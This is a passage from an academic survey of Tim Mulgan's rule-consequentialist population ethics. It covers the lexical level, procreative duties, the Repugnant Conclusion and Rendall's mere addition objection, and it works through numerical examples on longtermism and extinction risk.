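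The reply does even less to meet Weinberg's objection. If the burdens of teaching a code help to determine what is right, we have all the more reason to find out what they are. Mulgan does describe what would change his mind. If we discovered a community clearly flourishing more than ours under a different code, we should conclude that its code was better and try to adopt it. That makes the theory open to correction but doesn't supply the missing evidence about reproduction.

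### The lexical level

Mulgan thinks that some lives differ in kind, whereas in the example a life at 60 was only somewhat better than a life at 45. A person reaches the lexical level by living a reasonably successful autonomous life, relative to their society. Autonomy here involves choosing valuable goals and pursuing them with some success. People form their goals together with others, and most goals make sense only within a community, so nobody can reach the lexical level alone. Someone who cannot read might live above it in a village where few people read, but below it in a city where almost every job and public office requires reading. Mulgan denies that this amounts to relativism, because within any society we can reasonably defend only some ways of drawing the line.

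According to the lexical claim, once there is enough of a higher good, no amount of a lower good makes up for a significant loss of the higher. If the higher good is life above the lexical level, the claim is a view about value that departs from the Total View. But Mulgan leaves open whether the threshold belongs in the theory of value, in the code or in both. People could learn to treat their own central projects as different in kind from other good they might do, simply because a code that encourages this has the best results. A rule consequentialist could therefore keep the Total View and still teach people to think in terms of thresholds.

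Suppose that the lexical claim is true and that the lexical level in the invented society is 50, so the 60 extra children, at 45, fall below it. Suppose also that the duty would lower the 60 reluctant adults from 55 to 48. Together they would lose 420 units, far less than the 2,700 that the children would gain. But 60 people would no longer have lives above the lexical level, and if that is a significant loss, no number of extra lives at 45 can make up for it. Freedom is then better, even though the adults' loss is less than a sixth of what the Total View required.

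The result depends on where we set the lexical level. If it is 40, both the extra children and the reluctant adults live above it. Nobody is then trading a higher good for a lower one, so we again weigh 420 against 2,700. Small disagreements about what counts as a successful life can therefore determine whether people have a duty to reproduce.

The circularity that threatens Mulgan's account of value also arises here. We can know that the reluctant adults have lost something of the higher kind only if we know that the goals they gave up were valuable. But if the ideal code included a duty to have children, a life organised around avoiding parenthood might not count as the pursuit of a valuable goal, and forcing people out of that life would then not involve the same loss. Often we can tell that a goal is valuable before we know the code, since few people doubt that music, friendship and scientific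 research are worth pursuing whatever the code turns out to be. The appeal to creatures like us does not help, because psychology can show which goals people care about but not which of them are valuable.

### The flexible lexical rule

The rule Mulgan reaches in *Future People* permits you to have a child if you want one, provided you are reasonably sure the child will live above the lexical level and very sure that the risk of a life below the zero level is very small. If you don't want a child, you have no duty to have one. Weinberg finds this principle reasonable but suspects that a direct argument for it would be more persuasive than one that relies on rule consequentialism.

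The rule is stricter about risk than the Total View. Suppose a couple's child would have a three in four chance of a life at 80 and a one in four chance of a life at minus 40. The expected value is 50, so on the Total View, other things being equal, having the child would do good on average. Mulgan's rule forbids it because the risk of a life not worth living is much too high. If the lexical level is 50, the rule also forbids a couple to have a child who would certainly live at 45, even though the child's life would be worth living and nobody else need be worse off. The reluctant couples in the invented society could therefore obey a duty to reproduce only by breaking this rule.

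Mulgan's code can forbid people to create worthwhile lives, even though his theory is compatible with the Total View. He includes parental obligations in the code because they are easy to teach, since most parents already want to protect their children. People who have learnt to care about their children's prospects will naturally think about those prospects before conceiving. A rule that required people to look after their children but be indifferent to what sort of life they were creating would be harder to learn. This is plausible, though once again nobody has measured the difference.

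The rule sets a minimum and doesn't require parents to have the happiest child they can. In a variant of the Betty case, Debbie and Sally both choose on a whim to have a child in winter rather than summer. For medical reasons, Sally would have had the same child in either season, while Debbie would have had a different one. Parfit held that this difference between the cases doesn't matter morally. Mulgan thinks that both women have good reason to prefer summer, but that Sally may have an additional reason, since the child she had could have been better off.

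He also argues that human beings could not internalise Parfit's view, because it would require complete impartiality. This argument seems too quick, because a couple could be impartial between the children they might have and still love the child they do have more than anyone else's. If people can learn to do that, they can learn at least a limited version of Parfit's view.

Since *Future People*, Mulgan has asked how the code would change in much worse conditions. *How should utilitarians think about the future?* (Mulgan 2017) makes "What moral code should we teach the next generation?" the central question for utilitarians, and the answer is meant to cover futures broken by climate change as well as prosperous ones. The code can cover both more easily because the lexical level depends on the society. If it were fixed by the standards of today's rich countries, the code might forbid people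 in a poor and damaged world from having any children.

*From Brad to worse* (Mulgan 2022) considers a harder case, a world where human extinction is unavoidable and imminent but not immediate, and treats it as a challenge to rule consequentialism's commitment to procreative liberty. The reasoning in *Future People* could break down there. Hooker's reassurance that free people will keep the species going no longer applies. Many valuable goals depend on others carrying them on, so children born near the end might have lives worth living but no real prospect of reaching the lexical level. The flexible lexical rule would then forbid nearly everyone to have children. Yet if nobody had children, the last adults would grow old with no one younger to look after them, which is a reason for a code to require at least some births.

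## The Repugnant Conclusion and the value of a very large future

Mulgan's work contains two answers to the Repugnant Conclusion. On the lexical answer, Z is not better than A. On the answer from duty, Z is better, but no one is obliged to bring it about.

### What each answer gives up

Suppose the lexical level is 50. The 1,000 people in A all live at 80, above that level, and everyone in Z lives at 1. By the lexical claim, no number of lives at 1 could make up for losing the thousand lives in A. Accepting this claim means rejecting the Total View, and not only in extreme cases like Z. If 1,000 people at 51 are enough of the higher good, a world with only those people is better than one with a million people at 49, even though the first has 51,000 units of well-being and the second has 49 million.

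The answer from duty keeps the Total View, which Mulgan's 2009 chapter presents as an advantage for people who already hold that view. Many theories can combine the Total View with moderate duties by separating what we ought to do from what is valuable. Mulgan, however, still thinks that morality is ultimately about promoting value, and his theory is moderate only because human beings have to learn the code. But strictly speaking, anyone who gives this answer accepts the Repugnant Conclusion and is trying to make it harmless.

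If Z is better, and we choose the code by the total value of its results, the code should have people aim at Z if they could be taught to. Mulgan comes close to admitting this when he grants that rational agents who perfectly followed a fully impersonal code would produce better results than agents who gave special weight to particular people. If the ideal code for such agents is to maximise the good, those living in A would have a duty to turn it into Z.

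Human beings are different, but the burden of teaching them such a code is not enough to rule it out. Suppose learning it lowers each person's wellbeing by *c* units. Then *n* people who would otherwise live at 1 have *n*(1 − *c*) units between them. If *c* is less than 1, some large enough *n* will take the total above A's 80,000. When *c* is 0.5, for example, 160,001 people are enough. The burden rules out Z only if it is so heavy that life in Z would no longer be worth living. So Mulgan needs the stronger claim that people could not effectively learn the code at all, or that their attempts to reach Z would go badly wrong. Both are plausible. But people who find the Repugnant Conclusion repugnant are usually thinking about what life in Z is like, rather than about what we can learn.

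The two answers can support each other. Mulgan argues that most departures from the Total View would strengthen rule consequentialism's case for moderate duties. The lexical claim, if true, would therefore give us another reason not to aim at Z. However, the lexical claim has trouble with the mere addition paradox.

### Rendall's objection

Rendall, in *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons* (2015), argues that the paradox remains even if good lives are lexically better than mediocre ones. Rendall gives no figures, but we can illustrate the argument with a lexical level of 50.

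| Outcome | People and their level | Total | Average | Lives above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1,000 at 51 | 51,000 | 51 | 1,000 |
| J+ | 1,000 at 51 and 1,000 at 45 | 96,000 | 48 | 1,000 |
| K | 2,000 at 49 | 98,000 | 49 | 0 |

J is better than K on the lexical view because nobody in K reaches 50. J+ only adds worthwhile lives to J, so it seems at least as good as J. In the move from J+ to K, each better-off person loses 2 units and each worse-off person gains 4. This raises the total and the average and removes the inequality, so K seems better than J+. If both judgments are correct, then by transitivity K is better than J. Anyone who ranks J above K must therefore reject one of these judgments or give up transitivity.

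Mulgan's lexical claim implies that K is not better than J+, since levelling would leave nobody above 50. This is hard to accept. Suppose that J+ contained a billion people at 45 instead of a thousand. If everyone were brought to 49, the original thousand would lose 2,000 units in total and the others would gain 4 billion, yet the lexical claim would still imply that the change was for the worse.

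Rendall argues that we may give good lives absolute priority when deciding who will exist, but not when weighing some people's interests against others'. Suppose every Italian would rather see one opera than have any amount of beer. A government choosing between opera tickets for everyone and beer for everyone should buy the tickets. It doesn't follow that the government should take away everyone's beer money to send one more person to the opera.

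In the 2015 paper, Rendall accepts that "better than" may fail to be transitive in these cases, and claims to have explained the paradox but not solved it. An earlier version, presented under the same title (Rendall 2012), did offer a solution. In that version, J+ is worse than J because the inequality in J+ makes it better to move on to K, which is worse than J. A promise can have a bad effect in the same way, by making it best to do something less good than we would otherwise have done. If nobody could move from J+ to K, there would be nothing wrong with J+.

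This earlier solution sounds more like a reason not to *choose* J+ than a reason to think it is a worse outcome. Someone who accepts the Total View can give a similar reason without contradiction, because that view ranks K first, J+ second and J last. In this respect, the answer from duty withstands Rendall's objection better than the lexical answer does.

Mulgan could reply that the lexical level depends on the society. Where everyone lives at 49, perhaps a life at 49 is reasonably successful, so K has lost nothing of the higher kind. But if the level can drop that easily, it might also drop in Z. To prevent that, he would need a minimum that applies to every society, and the same problem would arise for populations just above and just below it.

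### Lexical views without a sharp line

A gap of two units is a small basis for a difference in kind. Rendall discusses a version in which lives in K differ from those in J only by one extra pricked thumb. He answers that "satisfactory life" is a vague term, so we should stop while lives are clearly satisfactory, just as a dieter should refuse the next chocolate bar while still clearly thin.

Parfit (2016) avoids the sharp line by denying that values are always precisely comparable. A larger population with slightly worse lives may be neither better nor worse than a smaller one, as with the writer and doctor in his example. Many such steps can still lead to a world that is definitely worse. On this view, J need not be better than K, though A is still better than Z.

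Parfit accepts the addition step but resists the levelling. In one of his cases, some people have a well-being level of 200, a million times as many are at 1, and levelling would put everyone at 2. He thinks this would make the world worse, because the levelled world would contain no art, science or deep love. He also considers the view that we ought to level anyway, because the same people would have more well-being in total, shared more equally. That view would require people to produce the worse outcome, whereas Mulgan's appeal to duty permits them not to produce the better one. When levelling only moves people from 101 and 95 to 99, Parfit says that the two worlds are imprecisely equally good. He admits that this is not plausible in itself, but finds it easier to believe than the Repugnant Conclusion.

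In *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, Fanciullo objects that imprecision arises only when lives differ in quality. Suppose the lives in Z are as wonderful as those in A but last one minute. We can get from A to this Z by shortening lives a little at a time while adding more people, and the comparison at each step is precise. Parfit's view therefore seems to imply that this Z is better than A. Parfit had suggested that such a conclusion would be less repugnant, since the best things in life would still exist, but Fanciullo argues that a revised version of the conclusion is nearly identical to the original.

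Nebel (2022), in *Totalism without Repugnance*, keeps the principle that more well-being is better but denies that a single number can measure it. Each life has an important component, which might include knowledge and friendship, and a trivial one, such as mild pleasure, and we add up each component separately. If any important gain outweighed any trivial loss, one excellent life would be better than any number of mediocre ones, which Nebel finds too extreme. So an important gain must exceed a threshold to outweigh every trivial loss. Suppose the threshold is 100, and a gain of exactly 100 outweighs trivial losses below 10,000. A gain of 50 then outweighs trivial losses below 5,000, and if the loss is larger, neither population is better. On this view, a thousand excellent lives can be better than any Z, though one excellent life may be neither better nor worse than a large Z.

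This view requires giving up the assumption that we can always rank two populations, and Nebel has since come to doubt that values can be incomparable in this way. The view also has the same trouble with levelling. Adding people whose lives contain only trivial goods never makes things worse, so Nebel has to deny that levelling is an improvement when it destroys enough of the important goods. With their lexical views, Mulgan, Parfit and Nebel all avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by denying, at some point, that a large gain to the worst-off makes the world better.

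### Multiplying future lives

Longtermism depends on adding up well-being across lives in a way that lexical views restrict. Mogensen points out in *What does the future ask of us?* that far more people could exist in the future than exist now. On the Total View, the lives of *N* future people with an average well-being of *u* are worth *Nu*, so raising the probability that these people exist by *p* is worth *pNu* in expectation.

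Published estimates of how bad extinction would be differ enormously depending on whether they include the people who would never live. Rendall cites two that are older than the longtermist movement. In 2004 Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction, "very conservatively", at $600 trillion, which is about $94,000 for each of the 6.4 billion people then alive, even if none of it is assigned to people born later. Carl Sagan and Richard Turco (1990) counted the people who would never live, and on that measure extinction was about a million times worse than a nuclear war that left survivors.

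To see the effect of such a multiplier, suppose that a million people will live in the future for each of the 8 billion alive today, or 8 quadrillion in all, each at level 50. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million is then worth 400 billion units, as much as the lives of everyone now alive if they are also at level 50. A simple consequentialist would have to accept almost any sacrifice to achieve that reduction.

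*Future People* appeared about a decade before philosophers started using the word "longtermism". The calculations below are an inference from Mulgan's theory, not an argument he makes.

Rule consequentialists also count future people, but do so when choosing the code. Under Hooker's criterion, every new generation learns the code, so every generation bears its burden. If a rule reduces the risk of extinction once, by one in a million, and imposes a burden of *c* units on each person, its benefit is 0.000001 × *N* × 50 and its total burden is *Nc*. *N* cancels out, so the rule is worthwhile only if *c* is below 0.00005.

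The result is different if the danger keeps returning. Suppose there could be a million generations of 8 billion people, and that each has a one in a million chance of being the last unless people follow the rule. Without the rule, we should expect only about 63 per cent of those people to live. A rule that removed the danger would be worth having even if everyone lost 18 units by following it. This result depends heavily on the number of generations at risk, but not on the number of people in each generation.

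These results assume that everyone bears the same burden. A rule that required sacrifices only from a generation in unusual danger would burden other generations very little, and the enormous benefits to those generations would again count in its favour. This fits Kaczmarek's view that rule consequentialism sets no limit on what we may have to do to prevent extinction. The result is similar if we ask only which code to teach the next generation, as Mulgan does in his later work. If we count the burden on that generation alone, but the benefits to everyone afterwards, a single one-in-a-million reduction in the risk of extinction would justify a loss of 50 units for each of its 8 billion members, which is all the well-being they have. Counting burdens and benefits this way seems lopsided if later generations will have to learn the code too.

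### Preventing extinction and creating more people

The lexical claim does little to weaken the case for preventing extinction if most future people would live above the lexical level, because extinction would then prevent a vast amount of the higher good. Nebel's view gives a similar result. Nebel considers a choice between a charity that will certainly give many people trivial benefits and one that might produce an important good. On this view, supporting the second is always permissible, but required only if the expected gain in important goods is large enough. A one in a million chance of saving 8 quadrillion excellent lives amounts to 8 billion such lives in expectation, which would presumably be enough.

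If everyone in the future lived at 45, their lives would still be worth living, and it would be good for humanity to survive. But no number of those lives would justify pushing large numbers of people today from above the lexical level to below it. Whether a very large future could justify that sacrifice therefore depends on how good the future will be, and on whether we judge it by our own society's lexical level or by that of the people who will live in it.

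The lexical claim also rules out sacrificing good lives to create an enormous population below the level, but not to create one just above it. If we add up well-being in the usual way among lives above 50, 2,000 people at 51 are better than 1,000 at 80, by 102,000 units to 80,000. So the claim blocks the Repugnant Conclusion but leaves a milder version, with lives at 51 instead of 1.

The code can treat preventing extinction and enlarging the population differently, even if the Total View does not. On that view, preventing the loss of 8 quadrillion future people to extinction is worth as much as adding 8 quadrillion people with the same wellbeing to a future that is already secure. But a society can use taxes and public institutions to share the cost of reducing extinction risks, while a duty to have more children would take over some people's lives. Extinction would also cut short the lives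 and projects of people who already exist. The code could therefore require serious efforts to prevent extinction without requiring anyone to make the population as large as possible.

In his later work *Utilitarianism*, Mulgan (2020) argues that concern for future people should dominate our ethical thinking and that a utilitarian ethic for the future must be collective and pessimistic. These priorities are close to those of longtermism, but much of his work concerns futures in which people have less than we do. A vast, flourishing population plays a smaller part in his work than in the usual longtermist argument.

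### Do the heavy demands return?

Towards the end of *Future People*, Mulgan divides morality into two realms. The realm of reciprocity concerns how members of a moral community, who can cooperate as rough equals, pursue their goals. Rule consequentialism applies in this realm, including to decisions about having children. The realm of necessity concerns the needs of people who lack the resources or capacities to take part in the community, and he thinks simple consequentialism works best there. Mulgan introduces this division because he concludes that, outside individual reproduction, rule consequentialism is too demanding for those who follow the code when many others do not. Weinberg wonders why he could not solve this problem too by appealing to how hard a demanding code is to teach, since he relies on that so often elsewhere.

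Weinberg reads Mulgan as placing future generations who are outside our moral community in the realm of necessity. We can't cooperate for mutual benefit with members of our own community who will live long after us, which suggests necessity, but we do pass our moral code on to them, which suggests reciprocity. Mulgan concedes that our obligations to them straddle the two realms.

If simple consequentialism governs even part of our relationship with the distant future, the heavy demands seem to return. To balance the realms, Mulgan uses Samuel Scheffler's idea that people may give their own interests extra weight. But when the future is this large, its value can outweigh our own interests whatever fixed weight we give them. Suppose you could reduce the risk of extinction by one in a trillion by giving up 10 units yourself. Even if your own interests count a thousand times as much as anyone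 else's, your loss counts as 10,000 units, against an expected benefit of 400,000.

Mulgan could try to limit the realm of necessity to needs. People who never exist have no needs, so within that realm we would have a duty not to leave future people in poverty, but no duty to make sure that they exist. This would keep the demands on us down, but it would also remove most of the longtermist reason for preventing extinction. Simple consequentialism combined with the Total View cannot make this distinction.

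The demands may be heavy even without the second realm. Sauchelli (2025), in *Rule Consequentialism and Demandingness*, does not discuss longtermism but doubts that teaching costs would keep either Hooker's or Mulgan's code undemanding. Buddhist novices learn an ethics based on the belief that there is no enduring self, and people have learnt to make extreme sacrifices for many causes, including terrible ones. Most liberal societies already have the schools and other institutions needed to teach children to care more about later generations. Sauchelli also questions whether difficulty in teaching explains what morality permits, since if we may spend fifteen minutes counting blades of grass instead of helping our neighbours, the reason is surely not that we would find it hard to learn to stop.

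Sauchelli does not think that a more demanding code would count against rule consequentialism. A theory that requires little of us now can be very demanding for people in a damaged future, who may have to bear much greater sacrifices than the ones we refused to make. This argument doesn't depend on the future being enormous. In Mulgan's *Philosophy for an Ending World* (2024), as PhilPeople summarises it, the world will certainly end in two hundred years. That leaves perhaps eight more generations, far too few for longtermist multiplication to have much effect, but their members could still reasonably object if we left them a ruined world.
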